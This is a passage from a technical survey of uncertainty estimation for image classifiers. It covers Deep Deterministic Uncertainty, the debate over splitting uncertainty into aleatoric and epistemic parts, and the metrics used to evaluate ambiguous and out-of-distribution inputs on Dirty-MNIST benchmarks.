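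This argument gives a useful lower limit only if L is below 1. For Dirty-MNIST, Mukhoti and colleagues set the normalisation coefficient to 3, chosen by cross-validation. The argument then provides no guarantee, and the case for DDU depends on its measured performance. In the shortcuts that reduce an image's resolution, they also averaged each 2 × 2 patch, because the usual version reads only the top-left pixel.

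#### Fitting and using the density

After training, the researcher passes the training images through the network once. For each class c, they compute the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of the features, and the class's share π_c of the training set. Together these define a density with one Gaussian (a multidimensional normal distribution) per class:

q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c),

where z is a feature vector. This step uses no OOD images.

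For a new image, the procedure first computes q(z). If the density is below a threshold, DDU classifies the image as OOD and disregards its class probabilities. Otherwise, high softmax entropy means that it is ambiguous and low softmax entropy that it is clean. The threshold also comes from the training data, apparently at the density that 99% of training images exceed. (The comparison in the printed pseudocode is the wrong way round, and would flag the familiar images.)

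The density should be high for a digit that could be a 4 or a 9 if the training set contains such digits. Some are labelled "4" and others "9", so they stretch both Gaussians towards the region between the classes. DUQ, an earlier single-network method, scores an image by its distance from the nearest class centre. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that an ambiguous digit lies between two centres, so DUQ can rate it as unfamiliar as an OOD image.

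#### Feature collapse

A classifier only needs features that separate its classes, so it may discard whatever makes a shoe different from a digit. If the shoe ends up with the same features as an ordinary 7, it also gets the same density. This is called feature collapse, and no density fitted afterwards can undo it. In Mukhoti and colleagues' plots for Dirty-MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped for LeNet and VGG-16, which lacked spectral normalisation, but not for a ResNet-18 that had it. The ResNet-18 result rules out collapse on those test images, but the overlap in the other two networks doesn't prove collapse, since a badly fitted density could have the same effect.

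Preserving distances between images also preserves the difference in brightness between digits and clothing, so DDU may benefit from that shortcut on Fashion-MNIST. Kotelevskii and Panov argue more generally that distance from the training data captures only part of epistemic uncertainty. The density does not measure how well the training labels determined the network's predictions near a familiar image.

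#### Why one mixture cannot serve both purposes

The fitted Gaussians also define class probabilities, q(y | z) = π_y N(z; μ_y, Σ_y) / q(z), but these generally can't replace the softmax layer's probabilities without a loss of quality. Mukhoti and colleagues show that good class probabilities and a good density generally require different Gaussians. The Gaussians of two classes must overlap widely to express ambiguity, but they must fit tightly around the data to describe where the features lie.

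One test used artificial points from three classes, with 4% of the labels deliberately wrong. Gaussians fitted only to predict labels had a log loss of 0.179 on the labels and 5.30 on the density. Fitting one Gaussian per class, as DDU does, gave 0.217 and 4.76, a better density estimate but worse label predictions. One point that was ambiguous because of the wrong labels had high entropy under the first fit and very low entropy under the second. The same fit is best for both labels and density only if the classes' features are perfectly separated, which is impossible with ambiguous inputs. DDU therefore keeps the softmax layer for aleatoric uncertainty and uses the Gaussians only for the density q(z).

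### Expected values on the three groups

The table shows what each score should do if the training set contains both clean and ambiguous digits.

| Score | Clean | Ambiguous | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − maximum softmax probability | low | high | unpredictable |
| Softmax entropy | low | high | unpredictable |
| Predictive entropy | low | high | high if members disagree |
| Expected entropy | low | high | unpredictable |
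| Mutual information | low | low | high if members disagree |
| Feature density | high | high | low unless features collapse |

No single score in the table has a different value for each group, so separating all three requires two scores, such as expected entropy with mutual information, or softmax entropy with feature density.

*Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* has a stricter expectation for OOD inputs. It plots mutual information against expected entropy and expects clean digits near the origin, ambiguous digits along the entropy axis, and clothing along the mutual information axis with expected entropy close to zero, as in the second row of the two-member example. But training doesn't force each member to be certain about clothing. If clothing appears in the upper middle of the plot, where both scores are high, the ensemble has still detected that it is unfamiliar.

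### The dispute over the additive split

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the split into expected entropy and mutual information as standard for active learning, OOD detection and deciding when a classifier should abstain. Wimmer and colleagues question whether expected entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, though they don't dispute the mathematics of the split.

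#### Ignorance and conflict

Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict among hypotheses, not ignorance. For example, if a model has no information about the probability that a digit is a 4 rather than a 9, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Epistemic uncertainty should then be at its maximum, but mutual information is only 0.193, because expected entropy accounts for 0.500 of the predictive entropy of 0.693. Mutual information reaches 0.693 only if the probability must be exactly 0 or 1, with even odds between them. A model in that state has more information, because its distribution excludes every intermediate value.

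This matters for the benchmarks because *probly* describes an input from an unseen distribution as the prototypical case of ignorance. If five members give a shoe probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for "4", and the rest for "9", the expected entropy is 0.513 and the mutual information is 0.180, so about three quarters of the uncertainty is counted as ambiguity. Ranking by mutual information would still place the shoe above the digits if every digit scored below 0.180. The objection is therefore more serious for someone who interprets the sizes of the two parts than for someone who only ranks images.

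Kotelevskii and Panov defend the split, although not as a direct reply. They divide a prediction's expected loss into the loss that would remain if one knew the true class probabilities and the excess from using other probabilities. For log loss, the first part is the entropy of the true probabilities. The true probabilities are unknown, so they substitute each posterior sample for them in turn and average the results. The excess loss of the averaged prediction is then the mutual information.

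On this reading, mutual information is the expected extra log loss from predicting with the average when one of the samples is correct. It is low under complete ignorance because many of the possible probabilities are fairly close to 0.5, and for those, predicting 0.5 adds little loss. If the true probability is either 0 or 1, predicting 0.5 always adds 0.693. Mutual information is therefore a good score for the loss caused by missing knowledge, but a poor one for how much knowledge is missing. It also isn't the only epistemic score the derivation can produce, since averaging at other points in the calculation gives others.

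The same reading explains another of Wimmer and colleagues' examples. If the probability of one class is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, mutual information is 0.04 bits. Moving the range to 0.45 to 0.85 keeps its width the same but doubles mutual information to 0.08 bits. Log loss penalises an error of a given size more heavily near 0 or 1, so the loss really is higher, though Wimmer and colleagues regard the increase as a defect.

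One of their objections appears to be mistaken, namely that mutual information can fail to rise when predictions spread further apart around the same average. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the expected entropy of the individual predictions. Spreading the predictions leaves the first unchanged, because the average stays the same, and lowers the second, because entropy is concave, so mutual information must rise. It is 0.020 for two members that predict 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.368 for two that predict 0.9 and 0.1. Their example does not support the objection because it compares distributions with different averages, 0.70 and 0.50. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the claim.

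#### Whether expected entropy measures ambiguity

The objection to expected entropy is harder to answer. Under complete ignorance, expected entropy is 0.500, although the true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 0.693. This value is an average over the possible class probabilities, so it also reflects epistemic uncertainty.

Wimmer and colleagues tested this by training on 1% to 100% of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used ensembles of ten networks and a Laplace approximation, which draws weights from a normal distribution around those of one trained network. If the split worked as intended, expected entropy would rise toward its true level as the training set grew. In three of the four cases, it started high and fell.

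They also trained models to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. On the polygons, mutual information was almost the only part of the uncertainty that rose with the Laplace approximation, while both mutual information and expected entropy rose with the ensemble. Aleatoric uncertainty has no correct value on the polygons, so the ensemble's result isn't an error in itself. But anyone who took its expected entropy as a sign of ambiguity would mistake a new kind of shape for a borderline rectangle.

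Wimmer and colleagues argue that adding the two parts is questionable. Before a model has seen any data, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, their difference is zero, so aleatoric uncertainty would have to be zero even for a digit that is a true 50/50 case. They suggest that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. The identity for entropies still holds because mutual information does not start at its maximum, but they criticise mutual information for this behaviour.

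#### A split based on variance

*An Isotropic Approach* instead uses a split that applies to each class separately. If p is the probability that a member gives to the class, then

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across members.

The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. In the two-member example, they are 0.25 and 0 for the ambiguous digit, and 0 and 0.25 for the shoe on which the members disagree. This split is also additive, and its epistemic part does not change when a range of predictions shifts without widening. Like mutual information, the epistemic part is lower under ignorance than under conflict. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083, which is a third of the 0.25 for a conflict between 0 and 1. The paper nevertheless presents the split as free of the defects that Wimmer and colleagues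 found, including the low value under ignorance.

For tasks that predict a number, *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) argues for mutual information because variance can miss disagreement about the shape of a distribution. Two models may predict the same average even though one predicts a single likely outcome and the other predicts two. The argument is weaker for classification, where the class probabilities fully describe each prediction.

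#### Whether more data would reduce it

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that mutual information doesn't always match the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. In the paper's construction, an input is either 0 or 1, and all the training data have input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At input 1, the label equals a hidden bit J, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Examples at input 0 provide no information about J, so mutual information at input 1 stays at ln 2 = 0.693 no matter how many are added. A single example at input 1 would reduce it to zero.

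One can avoid the contradiction by defining epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data of the right kind would reduce. Young accepts that this works, but a claim about reducibility must then specify where the new data would come from. If a classifier was trained on every digit except 4, a few labelled 4s could resolve its uncertainty about what a 4 is, but more examples of the other nine digits may never do so.

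#### Whether an ensemble estimates mutual information

Young also criticises using ensembles to estimate the epistemic part, which is a separate issue from the formula. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that mutual information requires the parameters to be random. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) adds the assumption that, once the correct parameters are known, the training data give no further information about a label. In the Bayesian version, each possible setting of the parameters has a probability given the training data. An ensemble replaces these probabilities with a handful of networks that differ in their random starting weights and training, and nothing guarantees that these networks represent the possible settings in the right proportions.

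Young proves that ensemble disagreement can mislead in both directions. If training leads every member to the same best predictor, their disagreement falls to zero even when the true mutual information is positive. In a model that fits its training data exactly, the variance among members can instead reflect their random starting weights, and it grows with the square of the scale of those weights even if the data stay the same. The exact formula comes from a simplified setting and may not describe a digit classifier closely, but it is a reason to repeat the comparison with a different initialisation before attributing a high epistemic score on clothing to what the ensemble learned from digits.

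## Metrics for accuracy, separation and calibration

Once every input has a score, researchers need to measure how well the scores separate clean, ambiguous and OOD inputs. They also need to check the class probabilities, because a score can rank inputs well even if the probabilities behind it are wrong. The table lists the main metrics by the question each is used to answer.

| Question | Metric | Inputs |
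|---|---|---|
| How often is the predicted label right? | accuracy | clean, ambiguous |
| Does a score rank one group above another? | AUROC | any two groups |
| How many familiar inputs set off an alarm if the threshold catches most OOD inputs? | false-positive rate at 95% detection | all three |
| What share of the alarms is right? | precision | all three, in realistic proportions |
| Does a score rise with the degree of ambiguity? | rank correlation with label entropy | clean, ambiguous |
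| Is the classifier right as often as its confidence implies? | expected calibration error | clean, ambiguous |
| How good are the class probabilities overall? | log loss, Brier score | clean, ambiguous |
| How far are the class probabilities from the true ones? | divergence from soft labels | inputs with soft labels |
| How many errors remain if the system declines uncertain inputs? | risk-coverage curve | all three |

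### Accuracy and its ceiling

A perfect classifier can reach 100% accuracy on clean digits, but not on ambiguous ones. If an image is a "4" with probability 0.55 and a "9" with probability 0.45, the most accurate strategy is to always answer "4", which is right 55% of the time.

The best expected accuracy on a group of n inputs is therefore the mean of the largest true class probability,

(1/n) Σ_i max_c p(c | x_i).

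For three images whose largest probabilities are 0.55, 0.80 and 0.95, the ceiling is 2.30/3 = 0.767. An accuracy of 0.75 would be close to the best possible on these images, although it would be very poor on clean digits. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) uses the two-class version of this formula to estimate the lowest possible error from soft labels, without the images or a trained model. Ishida and colleagues suggest that a classifier that beats the ceiling may have overfitted the test set.

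The generated labels for Weiss and colleagues' ambiguous test digits are split no more unevenly than 0.625 to 0.375. If the test labels occur in those proportions, the accuracy ceiling is between 0.50 and 0.625, so the average accuracy of 0.53 for classifiers trained on clean and ambiguous digits is close to the best any classifier could do.

When the probabilities come from a few votes, the estimated ceiling is too high on average. Suppose three people label an image that is a true 50/50 case. They all agree a quarter of the time, which gives a largest vote share of 1, and otherwise split two to one. The average largest share is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.667 = 0.75, although the true ceiling is 0.50. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that, with two classes, the estimate is always too high on average.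 The error shrinks quickly with more votes if most images are clear. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 votes per image, the paper shows that the error is at most 0.28 percentage points.

A mismatch between the votes and the test labels can cause a larger error. The people who voted for CIFAR-10H saw only the shrunken photographs, while the original CIFAR-10 labels come from searches for full-size pictures of each class. An accuracy ceiling based on the votes is too low for the original labels, and Ushio and colleagues show a network that exceeds it.

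Accuracy is undefined when a digit classifier is given an image of a shoe, because none of the ten digits is correct. Counting every answer as wrong would give every digit classifier a score of 0% on clothing.

### AUROC and the usual protocol

To compute an AUROC, a researcher chooses two groups, decides which should score higher, and finds the share of pairs, with one input from each group, that the score ranks correctly (ties count half). Suppose three clean digits have entropies of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and two ambiguous digits have entropies of 0.20 and 0.60. The ambiguous digit has the higher entropy in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6 = 0.83. A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank the groups in the wrong order.

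AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of the target group above the threshold against the share of the other group above it. The area under the curve equals the share of pairs, with one input from each group, that the scores rank correctly. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged. Researchers can therefore use it to compare entropies with feature densities, although the units differ. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found no paper on OOD detection that left it out.

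*Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* describes the usual protocol for the digit benchmark. Researchers train on MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST, measure accuracy on the MNIST test set, and compute two AUROCs. The first measures how well an aleatoric uncertainty score, usually expected entropy or softmax entropy, separates clean digits from ambiguous ones. The second measures how well an epistemic uncertainty score, usually mutual information or feature density, separates all the digits, clean and ambiguous, from images of clothing.

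### Crossed tests and the scatter plot

High values on both tests don't show that a model has two different scores. Suppose a score is 0.05 for every clean digit, 0.60 for every ambiguous digit and 0.70 for every item of clothing. It has an AUROC of 1 on both tests, so a researcher could present it as a perfect measure of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Crossed tests can reveal this problem by also using the epistemic score to separate clean from ambiguous digits, and the aleatoric score to separate digits from clothing. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) does this with photographs, evaluating each score on both an aleatoric and an epistemic task.

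| Test | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean against ambiguous | close to 1 | ideally close to 0.5 |
| Clean and ambiguous against OOD | no fixed target | close to 1 |

The aleatoric score has no fixed target on clothing because aleatoric uncertainty has no correct value there. A result well above 0.5 means the score also tends to rise on unfamiliar inputs, so a high value doesn't necessarily indicate ambiguity. This matters less if the system removes OOD inputs before it uses the aleatoric score, as DDU does.

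The crossed test of the epistemic score can make a harmless difference look serious. Suppose mutual information is 0.001 for every clean digit, 0.01 for every ambiguous digit and 0.30 for every item of clothing. The AUROC for clean against ambiguous is 1, the worst possible result on the crossed test, yet any threshold between 0.01 and 0.30 separates the clothing from all the digits. Such differences are likely because mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, which is close to zero on most clean digits. Comparing ambiguous digits directly with clothing helps show whether a high crossed AUROC reflects a fault in the score.

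A crossed AUROC of 0.5 can also be misleading, because ambiguity may strongly raise the score on some images and strongly lower it on others. For example, if every clean digit scores 0.10, half the ambiguous digits score 0.01 and the other half score 0.40, the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Mucsányi and colleagues also compute the rank correlation between a model's aleatoric and epistemic scores. A correlation near 1 means that the two scores order the images almost identically, so the second adds little information. A correlation of zero is not always realistic, because ambiguous photographs are relatively rare in ImageNet. A network therefore trains on fewer of them, and its epistemic uncertainty about them should be somewhat higher too.

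A scatter plot of mutual information against expected entropy shows the clean, ambiguous and out-of-distribution inputs together. Predictive entropy is the sum of the two coordinates, so points with the same predictive entropy lie on one diagonal line. A threshold on predictive entropy can't separate an ambiguous digit from an out-of-distribution shoe on the same diagonal, however far apart they are on the plot.

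*Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* relies on visual inspection of this plot to judge disentanglement. Inspection is useful for spotting unexpected clusters, but when there are tens of thousands of points, the points drawn last can cover thousands of others. The AUROC for each pair of groups is therefore needed to check what the plot appears to show.

### How the test mix changes AUROC

Researchers often describe AUROC as independent of the proportions in a test set. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, both state that class imbalance does not affect it. This is true of the ratio between OOD and in-distribution inputs. If a researcher doubles the number of OOD inputs by adding similar ones, the expected AUROC stays the same.

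The ratio of clean to ambiguous digits does matter, as the earlier calculation with shoes showed. If w is the share of clean inputs in the in-distribution group, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = w × (clean against OOD) + (1 − w) × (ambiguous against OOD).

Suppose, for illustration, that softmax entropy has an AUROC of 0.95 for clean digits against clothing and 0.40 for ambiguous digits against clothing. The pooled AUROC then depends on the mix of clean and ambiguous digits.

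| In-distribution test inputs | Share clean | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits only | 100% | 0.950 |
| Six clean digits per ambiguous digit | 86% | 0.871 |
| Equal numbers | 50% | 0.675 |
| Released Dirty-MNIST test set | 14% | 0.479 |

The last row uses the 10,000 clean and 60,000 ambiguous entries in the package by Mukhoti and colleagues, while the equal mix matches the test set described in their paper. The same network and score would look moderately useful on one version and worse than chance on the other. Pooled AUROCs can't be compared across papers unless the mix is known, and separate values for clean and ambiguous digits are more informative.

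### Thresholds and false alarms

An OOD detector needs a threshold, and AUROC doesn't show where to set it. Suppose one detector scores every digit 0.10 and every shoe 0.90, and another scores them 0.49 and 0.51. Both have an AUROC of 1. Any threshold between 0.10 and 0.90 works for the first detector, but a small shift in the scores could make the second misclassify many inputs.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a metric for this, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). For scores between 0 and 1, it averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds, and lower is better. The AUTC is 0.10 for the detector with the wide gap and 0.49 for the other. But the researchers acknowledge that stretching the scores can improve the AUTC without changing how the inputs are ranked. This makes it hard to use for comparing entropy with feature density, because they first have to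 be converted to the same range.

They also object to choosing a separate threshold for each OOD dataset, because a deployed system needs one threshold for all inputs. They tested ODIN, a detector based on an adjusted maximum softmax probability, on a network trained on CIFAR-10. With a threshold that flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 images as OOD, it missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet and 50.9% of the house numbers from SVHN, even though its AUROC on SVHN was 89.9%.

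#### False-positive rate at 95% detection

This metric is the share of in-distribution inputs that a detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of OOD inputs. Lower is better. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* uses this definition. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses the reverse, which is the share of OOD inputs accepted by a detector that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues also used the reverse definition for NINCO.

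The two definitions can give very different results when some inputs are ambiguous. Suppose entropy is 0.10 for the 90% of digits that are clean, 0.80 for the 10% that are ambiguous, and 0.50 for all clothing. A detector that flags 95% of the clothing needs a threshold below 0.50, so it also flags the ambiguous digits and has a false-positive rate of 10%. A detector that accepts 95% of the digits must accept some ambiguous ones at 0.80, so it also accepts all the clothing at 0.50 and has a false-positive rate of 100% under the second definition.

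Papers sometimes leave unclear which group the false-positive rate treats as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD images as the positive group but measures the false-positive rate when 95% of in-distribution data is correctly classified. Taken literally, this definition would always give a rate of 5%, so the benchmark presumably reports the share of OOD images accepted as in-distribution.

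#### Rare OOD inputs

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if OOD inputs are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs are OOD, and the detector flags 95% of these and 5% of the other 990. It flags 9.5 OOD inputs and 49.5 in-distribution inputs on average, so only 9.5/59, or about 16%, of its alarms are right. In general,

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of OOD inputs, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If half the inputs were OOD, the same detector would have a precision of 95%.

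An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which inputs cause the false alarms. If the 990 familiar inputs consist of 900 clean and 90 ambiguous digits, a detector with an overall rate of only 5%, or 49.5 false alarms, could be flagging 55% of the ambiguous digits as unfamiliar and none of the clean ones.

Many papers also report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. This curve plots precision against the detection rate. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses AUPR because AUROC is not ideal when one group is much more common than the other. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of OOD inputs, which would be 0.01 in the example above and 0.50 in a balanced test.

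AUPR depends on the proportion of each group in the test set, which may be very different in use. *OOD-RL-Bench* balances the groups in its main comparison, which makes its AUPR values easier to interpret but doesn't show how precise a detector would be if 1% of inputs were OOD. Readers can calculate precision for whatever share of OOD inputs they expect if they have the detection and false-alarm rates at a stated threshold.

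### Ranking degrees of ambiguity

AUROC treats each input as either ambiguous or not, but a digit with a soft label split 60/40 between two classes is more ambiguous than one split 95/5. When soft labels are available, researchers can calculate the entropy of each one and test whether the aleatoric score ranks the inputs in the same order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value with its rank and then computes an ordinary correlation. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they have no consistent relationship and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

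Mucsányi and colleagues use this measure with the label entropies from CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-ReaL. They note that even the best uncertainty score may not reach a correlation of 1, because many images have the same label entropy. If a fraction f of images has unanimous labels and the rest all have different entropies, a score without ties can reach a correlation of at most about √(1 − f³). This limit is 0.94 when half the images are unanimous and 0.52 when 90% are. A correlation of 0.45 would therefore be poor on the first dataset but close to the maximum on the second.

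Rank correlation also ignores the size of the entropies. If a network's entropy is twice the label entropy on every image, the correlation is perfect even though the network overstates the ambiguity.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence implies. Among images that it labels with a probability of 0.80, 80% of the labels should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by their highest class probability and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

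ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose one bin holds 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.90, of which 84 are right, and another holds 100 with an average confidence of 0.60, of which 62 are right. The gaps are 0.06 and 0.02, so the ECE is 0.04.

#### Errors hidden by pooling

Good calibration on pooled data can hide miscalibration within groups. Suppose a classifier labels 100 clean and 100 ambiguous digits, each with a confidence of 0.80. It gets all the clean digits and 60 of the ambiguous ones right. Its accuracy is 160 out of 200, or 0.80, which matches its confidence, so the pooled ECE is 0. But the ECE is 0.20 within each group, because the classifier is underconfident on clean digits and overconfident on ambiguous ones.

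With the same bins, the pooled ECE can't exceed the weighted average of the groups' separate ECEs. Errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin, so pooling can make calibration look better but not worse. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by one constant before the softmax, can't fix the miscalibration in this example. The network is underconfident on the clean digits and overconfident on the ambiguous ones, but the constant would move its confidence on both in the same direction.

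A classifier can have perfect calibration without using the input. Ushio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that always outputs the overall frequency of a class. If all ten digits are equally common, a classifier that gives each digit a probability of 0.1 is right 10% of the time, and its ECE is 0.

ECE also considers only the class that the network rates most likely. If an image is a "4" with probability 0.6 and a "9" with probability 0.4, a network can correctly give "4" a probability of 0.6 but wrongly give the other 0.4 to "7" without increasing its ECE. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes class-wise calibration, which checks the probabilities for each class separately and could detect that "7" never occurs in such cases.

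#### Voted labels and drawn labels

Most calibration tests use one label per image, often the one with the most votes. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) shows that a classifier that reproduces the human vote shares exactly would appear miscalibrated on such a test. Suppose 70% of people see a 4 and 30% see a 9, so the majority label is "4". A network that gives "4" a probability of 0.70 on images like this has 100% accuracy but only 70% confidence, so the test records a calibration error of 0.30 even though the probability matches the human votes.

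*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the effect with artificial points in three clusters, one of which has a true 70/30 split between two classes. Temperature scaling fitted to the voted labels reduced the ECE on those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%. On labels drawn at random in the true proportions, the same scaling raised the ECE from 6.26% to 9.64%. Almost all the remaining error was in the ambiguous cluster, where scaling had made the network more confident.

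They keep ECE but average it over 100 random draws of the labels, so a confidence of 0.70 is correct if the drawn label agrees 70% of the time. This fixes the problem with voted labels but not the problem with pooling, since the example with 100 clean and 100 ambiguous digits would give the same result with drawn labels.

### Log loss, Brier score and divergence

Log loss and the Brier score measure the quality of the whole set of class probabilities. If the label is y, the log loss is −ln p_y. The Brier score is Σ_c (p_c − y_c)², where y_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means their expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so a classifier can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence.

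When soft labels are available, researchers can also measure how far the predictions are from them, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_c π_c ln(π_c / p_c), where π_c is the soft label's probability for class c and p_c is the predicted probability. The table gives the expected results for an image that is a "4" with probability 0.6 and a "9" with probability 0.4.

| Predicted probability of "4" | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | Divergence |
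|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.480 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.778 | 0.560 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.848 | 0.784 | 1.175 |

Accuracy is the same in all three rows because the most likely class is always "4". In each row, log loss is higher than the divergence by 0.673, the entropy of the soft label. As Tao and colleagues note, this entropy does not depend on the prediction, so it is the lowest expected log loss any classifier can reach. A higher log loss on ambiguous digits than on clean ones therefore doesn't show that the classifier is worse there. The divergence excludes this entropy, so it is 0 for perfect predictions on either group.

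However, the divergence is sensitive to errors in the soft labels. If one of 50 people clicks "frog" by mistake on a picture of a cat, and the network gives "frog" a probability of one in a million, that click adds 0.02 × ln(20,000) = 0.198 nats to the divergence. The Brier score is less sensitive to such mistakes because it cannot exceed 2, while log loss and divergence have no upper limit.

None of these metrics works for feature density, which isn't a class probability. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) also points out that log loss combines how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones with how well it is calibrated. You can't tell from a change in log loss which of the two changed.

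### Selective prediction

A system that can decline to answer should be judged by the errors among the answers it gives, which the risk-coverage curve measures. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, starting with the most certain, and risk is the error rate on those inputs. Suppose five predictions, in order from most to least certain, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. As coverage rises from 20% to 100%, the risk is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5.

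The area under this curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, here 0.197. Ranking both errors last would give the lowest possible AURC, 0.130. *Average of Pruning* (2023) reports the difference, here 0.067, as excess AURC, which measures only the quality of the ranking.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC over AUROC for measuring how well a classifier's uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, because a worse classifier can have a higher AUROC. Suppose a classifier makes 10 errors in 100 predictions and has an AUROC of 0.70. If another classifier makes the same errors plus 10 more that are its least certain predictions, and the rest of the ranking stays the same, its AUROC is 0.85. AURC counts the additional errors because it measures the error rate directly.

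They similarly object that researchers usually test OOD detection by whether a score identifies a different data source, not whether it identifies the classifier's errors. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) goes further and groups misclassified in-distribution inputs with OOD inputs as "unknowns". It finds that methods that detect OOD inputs well can be poor at detecting ordinary errors.

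Treating ambiguous and out-of-distribution inputs as one group makes sense for a system that only has to decide whether to answer, but it removes the distinction that a three-group benchmark is meant to test. Suppose a test has 80 clean digits, 10 ambiguous digits whose labels are evenly split, and 10 shoes, and the classifier is right on every clean digit. If an uncertainty score gives the ambiguous digits and the shoes the same high value and the clean digits lower values, the system can answer the 80 clean digits without an error. No score could do better at 80% coverage, but this one doesn't show whether a declined input was ambiguous or out-of-distribution.

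Jaeger and colleagues remove misclassified in-distribution inputs when they test a score on new classes, so that ordinary errors don't obscure the result. This rule would discard about half of the ambiguous digits that are split evenly between 4 and 9, because whether "4" counts as an error depends on which label the benchmark happened to draw. These random removals would increase the share of clean digits among those that remain.

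The best uncertainty score for a model can depend on the task. *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* (Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues, 2022) tested an ensemble of ten networks on seven datasets of tabular records. Total uncertainty was better than epistemic uncertainty at detecting errors, with an average AUROC of 0.798 versus 0.748, but worse at detecting OOD records, with 0.506 versus 0.579. A simple measure of distance to the nearest training records, which did not use the ensemble, reached 0.639 on OOD detection.

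## Results on the handwritten-digit benchmarks

### The original Dirty-MNIST experiment

Mukhoti and colleagues trained three networks on a mixture of clean and ambiguous digits, then tested them on new digits and on Fashion-MNIST clothing. Two were ordinary networks, LeNet and VGG-16. The third, a ResNet-18, had the residual connections and spectral normalisation that Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) uses to keep dissimilar images apart in feature space. The table gives each network's expected calibration error (ECE) on the digits, and the AUROC of two scores for separating all the digits, both clean and ambiguous, from clothing.

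| Network | ECE | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 2.22% | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 2.11% | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 2.34% | 83.0% | 99.9% |

Softmax entropy was low for clean digits and high for the most ambiguous ones, as intended. The evidence is a histogram and the ECE, because the researchers give no AUROC for clean against ambiguous digits. The entropies of the clothing images overlapped heavily with those of the ambiguous digits, and the researchers concluded that softmax entropy cannot distinguish OOD images from in-distribution ones.

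An AUROC of 83% doesn't support quite such a strong conclusion. Half the test digits in the paper's version of the dataset are ambiguous, so 83% is the average of two AUROCs, one for clean digits against clothing and one for ambiguous digits against clothing. The AUROC for clean digits can't exceed 100%, so the one for ambiguous digits must be at least 2 × 83% − 100% = 66%. Softmax entropy was therefore higher for clothing than for ambiguous digits in at least about two thirds of pairs, probably in part because many of the "ambiguous" digits are nearly clean. That is better than chance but far too unreliable for flagging out-of-distribution inputs.

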